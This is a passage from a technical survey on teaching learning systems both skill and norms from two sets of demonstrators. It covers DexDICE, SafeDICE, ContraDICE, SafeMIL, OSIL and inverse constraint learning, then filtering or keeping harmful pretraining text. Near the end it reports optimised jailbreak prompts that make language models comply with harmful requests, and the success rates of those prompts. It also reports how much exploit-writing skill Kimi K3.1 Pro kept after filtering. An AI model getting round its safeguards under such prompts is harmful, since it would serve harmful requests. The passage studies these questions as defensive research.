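Seo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a policy that stays entirely inside the estimated safe region never enters the unsafe region. The conclusion holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the training data are unlucky. The theorem assumes that:

- the trusted demonstrations contain no unsafe pair at all
- the trusted pairs used to set the cutoff are independent draws
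- the discriminator's error is at most ε for every pair
- typical trusted pairs score more than 2ε when the discriminator is perfect
- the policy does nothing that is absent from the unlabelled data
- κ is greater than κ₀ + √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of trusted pairs and κ₀ is the share of trusted behaviour with low scores.

A perfect discriminator gives every unsafe pair a score of zero, since the trusted demonstrators never produce one. A real discriminator therefore gives each unsafe pair a score of at most ε. The condition on κ puts the cutoff above ε, so no unsafe pair passes.

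These conditions are demanding. With κ = 0.01, the value in the simulated experiments, and a confidence of 95%, the last one requires more than 18,000 independent trusted pairs even if κ₀ is zero. Ten trajectories are unlikely to supply that many, since successive moments of one run resemble each other. The theorem also requires the discriminators to achieve close to complete separation. On 11 tasks, the probability that the safe-region estimator scored a random safe pair above a random unsafe one ranged from 64% to 95%, where guessing would give 50%. It beat four standard alternatives on eight of those tasks.

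Even if every condition held, the theorem would not cover the policy that DexDICE deploys. Weighted cloning produces a Gaussian policy, which gives every possible action some probability. In a test on six tasks, 14.88% of actions fell outside the estimated safe region. Seo and colleagues added a filter that adjusts each proposed action until the discriminator accepts it, which reduced the figure to 0.88%. The average reward fell slightly, from 0.650 to 0.623, on a scale where 1 is the highest in the dataset. The filter can still fail if the policy reaches a situation where no acceptable action exists.

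An action outside the estimated region isn't necessarily harmful. On one running task, 38% of actions fell outside it before filtering, but the policy incurred only about a quarter of the permitted cost. The theorem seems most useful for explaining why the method should work with enough good data. A developer would still have to test the actual policy.

### Results in simulation

Seo and colleagues tested DexDICE on 38 simulated tasks, including running, steering around hazards and driving in traffic. Each task came with a large collection of recorded runs and a count of the violations in each run. A run was trusted if its violation count stayed under a limit. It was skilled if its reward exceeded that of 90% of the trusted runs, however many violations it had. Every method got ten trusted runs, ten skilled runs and the whole collection without labels. DexDICE kept its average violation count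 within the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks. On 19 tasks, it had or nearly tied for the highest reward among the methods that met the limit.

The most informative comparison is with DemoDICE, an older method that Seo and colleagues adapted to penalise departures from the trusted set. One version met the cost limit on 32 tasks, one more than DexDICE, but was the best safe method on only nine. In the driving tasks its average reward was 0.33, against 0.50 for DexDICE. The courier calculation predicts this slowness, although part of the gap may arise because this version trained only on the trusted runs. A version that also used the unlabelled data met the limit on only 12 tasks, and cloning the skilled runs alone met it on five.

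The benchmark's design guarantees some overlap between trusted and skilled runs. By definition, one trusted run in ten is also skilled, so a random sample of ten trusted runs contains at least one skilled run about 65% of the time. In real applications, the trusted demonstrators might never perform that well. The researchers therefore raised the threshold for skill on six tasks until no trusted run met it. DexDICE still met the cost limit on four, which suggests that the two groups can share enough individual steps even when they share no complete run.

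"Trusted" also has a weaker meaning here than in the theorem. A run with a few violations still counts as trusted if its total cost stays under the limit, and a policy passes by the same standard. DexDICE's average cost was about two-thirds of the limit. For a rule that a system must never break, these results are weaker evidence than the count of 31 might suggest.

In further tests on six tasks, DexDICE failed when it had only two trusted runs, too few to estimate the safe region reliably. It also failed when only one of the 20 skilled runs was safe, which left almost no overlap. It worked well between these extremes. In a separate test on one task with 200 runs in each set, it tolerated a moderate share of unsafe runs among the trusted ones.

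### A robot that learned from one operator

In the robot experiment from the first section, the operator's cautious and fast runs served as the trusted and skilled sets, and all 114 recorded runs made up the unlabelled set. The DexDICE policy reached the goal in all ten trials, in an average of 16.9 seconds, and never came within 65 centimetres of an obstacle, which Seo and colleagues counted as a violation. The policy cloned from the cautious runs succeeded eight times and took more than twice as long.

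DemoDICE, with the penalty and the unlabelled data, came closest. It reached the goal in eight of ten trials, took 15.9 seconds and spent 0.69% of its time too close to an obstacle. Both failures were timeouts after overly cautious detours. Ten trials are too few to show that a method with ten successes is more reliable than one with eight. If two equally reliable methods fail twice between them in 20 trials, a given method will have both failures about a quarter of the time. DexDICE had no violations, which is stronger evidence, though all the trials took place in one arena.

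The researchers set κ to 0.2 for the robot, so the safe region could leave out up to a fifth of the operator's cautious driving. For the couriers, that setting would have eliminated route B. It caused no similar problem for the robot, presumably because the robot could choose from a continuous range of speeds and paths, many of which were both fast and well clear of the obstacles.

### Safe CoR and learning by trial and error

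The earlier *Safe CoR* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also uses two kinds of expert, but in a less restrictive setting where the learner practises in the environment and receives an explicit reward and an explicit cost at each step. The demonstrations only help to guide it. A "constraint reward" between 0 and 1 measures whether the current situation is closer to those of the reward expert, who aims only for performance, or those of the safe expert. It is 0.5 when both are equally close and rises towards 1 near the reward expert.

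Kwon and colleagues multiply this number by 0.1 and add it to the reward, so the learner gains by resembling the reward expert. They also multiply it by 0.01 and add it to the cost, so the same resemblance leaves less room for violations. This is closer to a penalty than to a support constraint, because it depends on average distance and has no boundary. Copying slowness should be less of a problem than in DemoDICE, however, since the learner finds out directly which actions earn reward and which incur cost.

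The researchers added Safe CoR to several existing algorithms, with mixed but mostly good results. In a driving simulator, it raised one algorithm's score by 29.6% and cut its violations by 61.9%. The resulting policy had about as few violations as the safe expert and reached its destination in 93% of episodes, compared with 62% for that expert. On a real wheeled robot, Safe CoR nearly doubled another algorithm's reward and reduced its violations from about 19 to none. But it lowered the share of driving episodes in which a third algorithm reached its destination from 17% to 2%. In a simulation of the wheeled robot, it nearly tripled a fourth algorithm's reward but increased its violations from none to about 15.

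Explicit costs make this approach much less dependent on what the safe expert happens to show, because the learner can try something that neither expert did and find out whether it is acceptable. But somebody has to write the cost function, and the learner has to make mistakes while it practises. DexDICE is for cases where neither is possible. Inverse constraint learning would infer a cost function from demonstrations, and SafeDICE, another method related to DexDICE, learns from examples of violations.

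### Skills that the trusted set never shows

The main drawback of the support constraint is that a learner can't use any skill missing from the trusted set. Route D, for example, is fast and legal, but only skilled couriers can drive it. If skilled couriers take A on 5% of runs, B on 25%, C on 50% and D on 20%, and trusted couriers take only A and B as before, DexDICE again produces A 17% and B 83%. It rejects both C and D because their trusted ratios are zero, and neither more data from the same couriers nor a different κ will change that.

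In practice the boundary is blurrier. A discriminator is a neural network, so it may accept an action that no trusted demonstrator took if it resembles actions they did take. This could allow welcome changes, such as turning a corner slightly faster, but also potentially unwelcome ones, such as driving slightly closer to a cyclist.

The loss is probably worst in emergencies. A careful driver seldom skids, so the trusted set may contain no examples of recovering from a skid, while the reckless drivers in the skilled set may have plenty of practice. If the policy gets into a skid, the constraint rules out the responses needed to recover. Situations like this, where no action is acceptable, limit the filter described above.

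The constraint can also be too loose. It checks one pair of situation and action at a time, so it permits any sequence of steps that are individually acceptable. This flexibility lets a policy outperform both groups of demonstrators, but some norms concern the whole sequence. For example, every hour of a courier's 16-hour shift may look like an hour that some trusted courier drove. DexDICE cannot detect that the shift as a whole is dangerous unless the description of the situation includes the time since the last break.

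The developer can recover much of the lost skill by adding a few examples to the trusted set. If trusted couriers took B on only 1% of runs instead of 10%, the learner's use of B would fall from 43% to 18% under the penalty with weight 1. Under the support constraint, it would stay at 83%, as long as κ was no more than 1%. One good example in a hundred could therefore be enough if the discriminator learns to recognise it.

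The trusted couriers don't have to supply these examples. The developer only has to endorse the conduct, so a reviewer could go through the skilled couriers' runs and move the legal ones on D into the trusted set. This would work well where violations are easy to see, as with illegal routes, but it is harder where judging the conduct takes the same expertise as performing the task.

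## Learning norms as constraints or from examples of violations

DexDICE needs one set of demonstrations for skill and another for conduct, but a developer can sometimes do without one of them. If the task has a measurable reward, such as the minutes a courier saves, a learner can pick up the skill by practising and use demonstrations only for the norms. If nobody has collected examples of good conduct, the developer may still have records of bad conduct, such as dashcam footage of accidents or chatbot replies that users reported as toxic.

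### Switching between a skilled policy and a norm-abiding one

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, built a system that learns skill from a reward and norms from demonstrations, and tested it on the video game Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points for each dot eaten and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 if a ghost catches them. Two special capsules make the ghosts edible for a while, and each ghost eaten is worth 200 points. The researchers chose "do not eat ghosts" as the norm and conveyed it to the learner only through 100 demonstration games. The system works in four steps:

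1. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the demonstrations, as a weighted sum of dots eaten, ghosts eaten, wins and losses. The weight on ghosts came out strongly negative.
2. Reinforcement learning on the inferred reward produces a constrained policy. It averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. No player can score more than 1,370 without eating ghosts.
3. Reinforcement learning on the game's own points produces a reward policy, which averaged 1,676 points.
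4. A contextual bandit decides at each moment which policy controls Pac-Man. This is an algorithm that learns by trial and error which option pays best in which context. The context here was the distance to the nearest edible ghost.

After each move, the bandit receives the payoff

λ[r_C + γV_C(s′)] + (1 − λ)[r_R + γV_R(s′)].

Here r_C is the inferred reward for the move and r_R is the points it earned. V_C and V_R estimate what the constrained policy and the reward policy, respectively, would collect from the next situation s′ onward, and γ discounts future rewards. The developer sets λ, the weight on the norm.

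Pac-Man ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when it was above 0.22. A rough calculation explains the sudden change. The researchers rescaled the inferred weights to match the size of the game's own, which makes eating a ghost worth about −930. Ignoring future rewards, eating one is worthwhile if 200(1 − λ) is greater than 930λ, or when λ is below about 0.18. The norm is therefore a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. With λ at 0.4, Pac-Man would leave a 200-point ghost alone, but by the same calculation he should eat one worth 1,000 points.

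At moderate values of λ, the bandit learned to use the reward policy when no ghost was edible and the constrained policy when at least one was. Noothigattu and colleagues chose to combine policies rather than rewards or data because this lets an observer see which policy is in control.

The experiment is a weak test of the two-source problem, because the demonstrators were already skilled. They were copies of a program trained on the game's points with a penalty of 1,000 for each ghost eaten, and they made 3% of their moves at random. The constrained policy reached 93% of the maximum score possible without eating ghosts, so the reward policy could add little. The researchers also supplied a feature that counts ghosts eaten, so the learner only had to find its weight, whereas a developer of driving software might not know which features matter.

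Switching can also fail at the handover because the reward policy plans as if it will stay in control. A courier system might drive to the entrance of the illegal route C and only then hand over to the law-abiding policy, which has to turn back. The V_C term penalises such positions, but the bandit can avoid them only if its context distinguishes them from harmless ones.

### Inferring a prohibition

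Inverse constraint learning looks for a limit on behaviour instead of a price. The learner knows the reward and observes demonstrators who pursue it while obeying an unknown constraint. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a loop in which the learner first finds the best policy without any constraint. If that policy goes somewhere the demonstrators never go, the learner marks the place as forbidden and plans again, until its policy matches theirs. Leaving out a term that favours varied behaviour, the problem is

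max over c, max over λ, min over π of { E_demo[r − λc] − E_π[r − λc] − λε }.

E_demo and E_π are the expected totals under the demonstrators' behaviour and the learner's policy π. The reward is r, the unknown cost is c, and ε is the amount by which the policy's cost may exceed the demonstrators'. Training chooses π to maximise reward minus cost, with the cost weighted by λ. The weight λ rises as long as the policy's cost exceeds the demonstrators' by more than ε. Training also adjusts c to assign more cost to whatever the policy does that the demonstrators don't.

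Many cost functions fit the same behaviour. If couriers use only routes A and B, they may be obeying a ban on C, a ban on both C and a scenic road E, or a ban on everything they didn't do. The usual remedy is to choose the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the behaviour. For example, suppose the rewards are 0 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and −2 for E, and the probability of each permitted route is proportional to exp(reward). Forbidding C makes every observed run 3.4 times as probable, because couriers would otherwise take C most of the time. Forbidding E as well raises the probability of each run by only another 1.6%, so a modest penalty on the number of prohibitions leaves E permitted.

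This rule treats an omission as a prohibition only when the omitted action was tempting, which makes it more selective than DexDICE's rule. But when trusted demonstrators omit a legal action because they lack the skill for it, the learner is more likely to forbid that action the more valuable it is. For example, trusted couriers don't use route D, the fast legal route that only skilled couriers can drive. Because D is very tempting, the learner forbids it as readily as C.

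Slow driving causes a similar mistake. The trusted couriers take A on 90% of runs although B has the higher reward. To explain this, an inverse constraint learner has to give B a penalty of about 4.2, which treats fast legal driving as a serious violation. Inverse constraint learning therefore needs trusted demonstrators who are good at the task, and in the two-source problem they may not be.

If the reward is unknown too, the ambiguity grows. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that observers can determine less about an expert's reward when a safety constraint limits what the expert does. Most methods therefore take the reward as given, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan,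 Xu and Liu, 2024) removes the need for practice, but its method still uses observed rewards.

One clear advantage of a ban over a penalty is that it still holds when the values of the options change, as Liu and colleagues illustrate with two paths. Suppose a shortcut is worth 10 and a detour 9, and the demonstrators always take the detour. Either a ban on the shortcut or a penalty of 1.5 for taking it would explain this. If roadworks then reduce the detour's value to 8, a learner with the penalty takes the shortcut, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty, while a learner with the ban keeps to the detour. The demonstrations showed only that the demonstrators valued the norm at more than one point, not how much more. A ban is safer when the norm is absolute, but it also holds in situations where the demonstrators would have made an exception.

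Costs can also apply to a whole run instead of a single step. A learner that uses such a cost could in principle discover that a 16-hour shift is forbidden even though each hour of it looks normal.

### Subtracting the violators

In *SafeDICE*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied the case where a developer has a small set of labelled violations and a large unlabelled pool of good and bad behaviour. The labelled violations earn high rewards, so they come from demonstrators who are skilled but break the rules.

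Maximising the KL divergence from the violations while staying close to the unlabelled pool does not reliably rule out violations, because the divergence has no upper limit. If the labelled runs all use C, a policy that takes A in one run out of a hundred and C in the other 99 is already infinitely far from them, so the objective cannot rank it below a policy that never takes C. *UNIQ* (2024) also maximises distance from undesired behaviour, using the unlabelled pool to approximate its objective.

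SafeDICE instead subtracts the violators' behaviour from the pool. It assumes that the pool is a mixture U = (1 − α)P + αN, where N is the violators' behaviour, P is the behaviour to copy and α is the violators' share, so P = (U − αN)/(1 − α). The share is unknown, so SafeDICE uses the largest α that leaves no negative probabilities, which is the smallest value of U/N over all actions. This estimate is exact if the violators do at least one thing that the others never do.

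For the couriers, the result depends on what the developer labels as a violation.

| Behaviour | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of 90 skilled and 10 trusted runs | 13.5% | 23.5% | 63% |
| After subtracting the illegal runs | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| After subtracting everything skilled couriers did | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Labelling individual runs as violations removes the illegal runs and keeps the skilled couriers' legal use of B. Labelling couriers as violators also subtracts the skilled couriers' good runs, which leaves only the trusted couriers' slow driving.

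Jang and colleagues reported that SafeDICE led to fewer violations than four other methods on nearly all their measures in five simulated tasks. But Seo and colleagues later found that it exceeded the cost limit on 20 of their 38 tasks, and they attribute this to labelled violations that did not cover some unsafe behaviour.

### Approaching experts while avoiding bad examples

Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, use labelled examples of both kinds. Their method, ContraDICE, minimises

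KL(d ‖ good) − α KL(d ‖ bad),

where d is the learner's distribution over situations and actions. Subtracting a divergence can make such a problem hard to solve, but they prove that this one stays convex when α is at most 1. The reason is that the two divergences contain the same term, d log d, which cancels in part and leaves (1 − α)d log d.

ContraDICE was tested on 18 datasets from simulated walking, hand manipulation and kitchen tasks. For each walking task, the good set was a single expert run, and the bad set was ten runs by a random or mediocre policy. The unlabelled pool contained many more runs like the bad ones, plus 30 expert runs. ContraDICE averaged 94.1 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, compared with 78.8 for a version that ignored the bad set and 19.5 for SafeDICE.

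This is good evidence that bad examples can teach skill, but the bad demonstrators here were mostly incompetent, so moving away from them and moving towards the expert both improve performance. When violators are skilled, moving away from them conflicts with performing well. For a single choice and α = 0.5, the best policy gives each route a probability proportional to good²/bad, where good and bad are the route's probabilities under the two sets of demonstrators. If the trusted couriers are the good set and the skilled couriers the bad set, the learner takes A on 99.8% of runs. It is slower than the trusted couriers because it avoids B as something that violators do.

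A different choice of sets gives a much better result. Suppose the skilled couriers are the good set, and the bad set contains only their illegal runs, apart from 1% of A and 1% of B included by mistake. The same formula then gives A 4%, B 89% and C 7%. The learner still breaks the law occasionally, but it keeps most of the skill.

### SafeMIL and OSIL

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran developed two methods that, like SafeDICE, need only a few labelled violations and a pool of unlabelled demonstrations. Both train a network to assign a cost to each step, even though each label applies to a whole run.

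*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) trains a network on pairs of groups of short excerpts, one group from the violations and one from the pool, typically with 128 excerpts in each. The network learns to give the violation group the higher average cost. An excerpt from a violating run may show good driving, but such excerpts matter less in the average of a large group. SafeMIL then clones the pool, weighting each run by exp(−total estimated cost/β), where a smaller β makes the selection stricter.

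The experiments used 50 violating runs and 200 unlabelled runs for each of six simulated tasks. In three tasks the agent had to move fast without breaking a speed limit, and in the other three it had to navigate around hazards. The other methods were plain cloning of the pool, SafeDICE and two methods that weight the pool by a learned score. The table gives each method's average cost per run minus that of a reference policy with access to the true rewards and costs, so negative numbers mean a lower cost than the reference.

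| Task | Plain cloning | Best other method, including cloning | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (speed limit) | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer (speed limit) | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant (speed limit) | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Circle (navigation) | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Goal (navigation) | 10.3 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Button (navigation) | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was clearly the safest on the speed-limit tasks, with little or no loss of reward. The navigation results are mixed. On the Goal task, the violating runs earned almost the same reward as the compliant ones (22.97 against 22.70), so avoiding violations should have reduced reward very little. But SafeMIL's policy earned about 14% less than the plain clone, on a scale where a random policy earns zero, possibly because it discarded some useful behaviour along with the violations.

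*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) drops SafeDICE's assumption that every run in the pool is either clearly good or clearly bad. Its cost network also learns from comparisons between violating and unlabelled excerpts. A second network, the cost critic, estimates the future cost of each action. The policy then learns to imitate the whole pool, with a penalty on the future cost the critic predicts. The penalty's weight rises when the policy's actions have a higher cost than the recorded ones. In the courier example, a strong enough penalty on C would give A 36% and B 64%, the same result as subtracting the illegal runs.

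On the same six tasks, but with a pool of runs at all levels of cost, the best competing method's average cost was nearly 2.8 times OSIL's. SafeDICE did about as badly as plain cloning on most tasks. On Circle, the researchers tried sets of 5 to 50 labelled violations. OSIL was less safe with fewer of them, but it still outperformed the alternatives at each size. It also outperformed them when a fifth of the labelled violations were really ordinary runs from the pool.

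### One bad turn in a good run

Labelling a whole run takes less work than judging every moment of it. But if a skilled courier crosses one red light in an hour of otherwise good driving, the label covers the whole hour. The learner therefore has to work out which steps were at fault, and most of these methods do so by comparing how often each step appears among the violations with how often it appears in the pool.

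Suppose skilled couriers take corners tightly but legally on every run and cross a red light on 70% of runs, while trusted couriers do neither. The violation set contains only runs that cross a red light, so every run in it also has tight cornering. If the pool contains 90 skilled and 10 trusted runs, tight cornering is 1.1 times as common among the violations as in the pool, and crossing red lights is 1.6 times as common, so the learner can attribute the violations mainly to the red lights. If the pool contains 10 skilled and 90 trusted runs, the ratios are 10 and 14, so tight cornering looks almost as bad as crossing a red light.

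Only the skilled couriers' legal runs distinguish the skill from the violation. If skilled couriers crossed a red light on every run, the ratios would be equal, and comparing frequencies could not separate the two. A developer who wants to keep the skill should therefore look for more legal runs by skilled drivers, since more labelled violations would not help.

SafeDICE and ContraDICE compare individual pairs of situation and action, so they can keep the good steps of a bad run. They also partly penalize earlier steps that lead to a violation. This is appropriate when a courier speeds towards a light and can't stop in time, but it can wrongly penalize an ordinary approach that happened to end in a violation. ContraDICE can also credit a step for appearing in the good set. That protects skills the trusted demonstrators share with the violators, but not skills that only the violators have.

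SafeMIL estimates a cost for each step but weights the run as a whole. With β = 0.5, the value in the experiments, a run whose only fault is one step with an estimated cost of 1 gets a weight of exp(−2), so its hundreds of good steps count only 14% as much as those of a faultless run. Burnwal and colleagues also tried weighting each step by one minus its own cost, which would remove only the bad step. The results were similar on the two tasks where they compared the versions. However, the labelled violations in the SafeMIL tests had average costs between 88 and 325 per run, compared with 10 to 16 for compliant runs. These demonstrators broke the rules much more than once, so the comparison is weak evidence about runs with a single bad step.

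OSIL's critic can steer the policy away from one action without discarding the rest of the run. But its cost network also learns to represent steps from the same excerpt as similar, which can lead it to penalize the steps near a violation too. This part of the training seems to help in these tasks, since removing it made the policies less safe overall. It might do more harm when a violation lasts only an instant.

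The clearest evidence of misplaced blame comes from a test in which Burnwal and colleagues gave OSIL the true costs instead of learned ones. This made almost no difference on the speed-limit tasks. On Goal and Button, the version with learned costs also kept violations low but earned less reward than the version with true costs, apparently because the learned network had penalised some harmless and useful behaviour.

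Methods that learn from violations can also penalise too little. If no labelled run shows a courier driving on the pavement, the learner has no reason to avoid it when it appears in the pool. DexDICE makes the opposite error by forbidding whatever the trusted set omits. Adding every kind of bad run to the violation set does not reliably solve the problem. When the set included runs with low rewards as well as runs with high costs, none of the methods learned a safe policy on the two tasks tested. There are many ways to drive badly, so a small set spread over all of them contains few examples of the violations that matter.

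## Filtering, keeping or labelling bad material in pretraining data

Much of language models' pretraining text was written by capable people behaving badly. Expert hackers explain how to break into computers, and gifted polemicists abuse their opponents. A developer can remove such text, keep it and correct the model later, or keep it with a label that marks the conduct as bad.

In the courier example, the clone takes A and B in the same proportions whether the developer deletes the illegal runs or tags every run as legal or illegal and then asks for legal driving. A clone of the untouched pool keeps breaking the law until further training corrects it. The choice matters more for language models because they apply what they learn from one text to many others. A model trained without hackers' writing may write worse code or fail to recognise an attack, but a model trained on it may be able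 to hack.

### How filters work and what they cost

The simplest filter is a blocklist. C4, a widely used collection of web pages, originally excluded every page that contained any word from a public list of obscenities. This takes little compute, but a list of words can't distinguish abuse from a novel with swearing in it.

A classifier gives each document a score, and the developer removes everything above a threshold. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used the Perspective service, which was trained on forum comments that people had rated for profanity, insults and threats. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and they tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.95. They point out that Perspective wrongly flags some neutral text and reflects the values of its raters.

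When bad text is rare, most of the documents that even a good classifier removes are harmless. Suppose 1% of documents are bad, and the classifier flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the rest. It then removes 0.9% of the corpus correctly and about 5% by mistake, so roughly 85% of what it deletes is harmless. Misses also matter, because if a filter overlooked a tenth of the couriers' illegal runs, the clone would still take C about 15% of the time.

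Using a blocklist and a classifier together reduces the computation needed for filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They built a blocklist by having a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the corpus, passed without further review, leaving a small classifier to review the rest. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the language model. In the last phase of pretraining, the blocklist alone would have removed 9.4% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 5%.

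O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered text and found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models still lacked knowledge of the filtered subject after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about it. Safeguards added after pretraining failed much sooner. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

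Removing toxic text seems to do more harm to a model's general abilities. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered versions of public datasets. Removing toxic documents made the models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at general tasks. Removing low-quality documents increased toxicity but improved performance, even though it also shrank the training set.

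Toxicity and quality tend to go together in pretraining data. Highly toxic documents had better text quality on average than documents with low toxicity, and books were both high in quality and the most toxic source. This is the two-source problem in pretraining, though in a milder form than the scores might suggest. A novel with a convincing villain scores as toxic even though its author did nothing wrong, and quality classifiers are often trained with books as examples of good text.

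Filtering may hurt performance partly because it leaves less text to train on. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes experiments with small models in which 3.4% of the training sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing these sentences reduced the models' bias significantly and hurt performance slightly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less. If that holds for larger models, a developer could recover the lost performance by adding other text. The smaller amount of text can't fully explain Longpre and colleagues' results, though, since their quality filters removed text and improved performance.

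A developer can also edit a document instead of deleting it, which makes sense when a skilled writer breaks a norm only in passing. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite toxic posts from the forum 4chan while trying to keep any useful facts. The rewritten posts scored as less toxic than conversations generated from scratch by the same kind of model. Rewriting worked less well in the BabyLM experiments, where it improved performance slightly but barely reduced bias, possibly because the rewriting model introduced its own biases. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which individual tokens make a model toxic and suppresses their influence during training, which reduced toxicity up to tenfold compared with ordinary training. The model can still learn from the rest of the document, as with the methods that penalise one bad step instead of a courier's whole run.

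### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skill

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, but *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that its ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily with more post-training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

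The company then tested the model on real, recently disclosed flaws. Given a program's source code and a short hint, the model had to make the program run code that the model chose. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Filtering therefore removed fewer than 10 of the 57 percentage points that the new training would otherwise have added.

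The cuts probably came too late to do much more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so it inherits whatever K3 learned about security in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered from the beginning. Exploiting a flaw also depends heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The company's stated aim was modest. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes it as wanting to avoid releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

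Moonshot was trying to remove a skill, whereas in the two-source problem the developer wants to keep the skill and remove the conduct. The result is mildly encouraging for that developer, since the model kept most of the skill without the material that demonstrates it most directly. But the test measures only what the model can do when asked, not whether filtering made it less inclined to attack anything unasked.

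### Keeping toxic text and correcting the model later

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that removing toxic text can make a model harder to correct. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text from C4 plus text from 4chan. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, which raised the total from about 20 to 26 billion tokens. They trained each version twice. Because the amount of clean text stayed constant, no version could do worse for lack of it.

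Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A network often represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations. When there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|,

where each v is a direction of length one. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for slang, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units along the slang direction. At an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large.

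Li and colleagues first tested whether adding examples of a rare feature makes it less entangled with other features. They used a tiny network with 12 features and four dimensions, where at least one pair of features must overlap by 0.43 or more. Features that were rare in the training data started out more entangled than the others, but their entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8 as examples were added. By analogy, a model that has seen very little toxic text may store toxicity mixed up with other features, so suppressing it does more damage.

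They trained a probe on each attention head in the OLMo models. An attention head is a small component that passes information between words, and a probe is a simple classifier that uses the head's activations to predict whether the input text is toxic. A more accurate probe suggests that the head represents toxicity more distinctly. With 25% 4chan data, the probes were more accurate on average, but only by about one percentage point. The model also had more heads with very accurate probes, which mattered more for what followed.

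Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic:

- Prompting adds an instruction to be respectful and avoid toxic content.
- Steering shifts the activations of 30 selected heads away from toxicity while the model writes.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example replies.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two replies.

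The table compares models trained with no 4chan data and with 10% 4chan data. Perspective scored toxicity from 0 to 100 on two tests, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicity, no 4chan | RealToxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
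|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

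Without correction, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but after every correction it was less toxic. Steering worked best with 10% 4chan data and got worse above that, although it still did better than the clean model. Li and colleagues consider the 10% figure specific to their setup, and they don't recommend 25%.

The strongest steering damaged the 4chan model's writing, which makes its result less impressive than it looks. A loss of 2.62 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.23 corresponds to 25. It is fairer to compare settings that do similar damage, such as medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one. In that comparison, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).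 The results for prompting, weak steering and DPO are better evidence, because the 4chan model was less toxic on both tests at nearly the same loss.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts optimised to make them comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one. The test used only 200 prompts, so chance could plausibly explain the gap.

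The study used small models, little text by current standards and a single toxic forum, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication. It also tested only part of the two-source problem. Training on 4chan posts helped the model represent toxicity more clearly, but those posts don't demonstrate expert skill, so the results don't show whether a model can learn a skill from demonstrators with bad values and keep that skill after its behavior is corrected.

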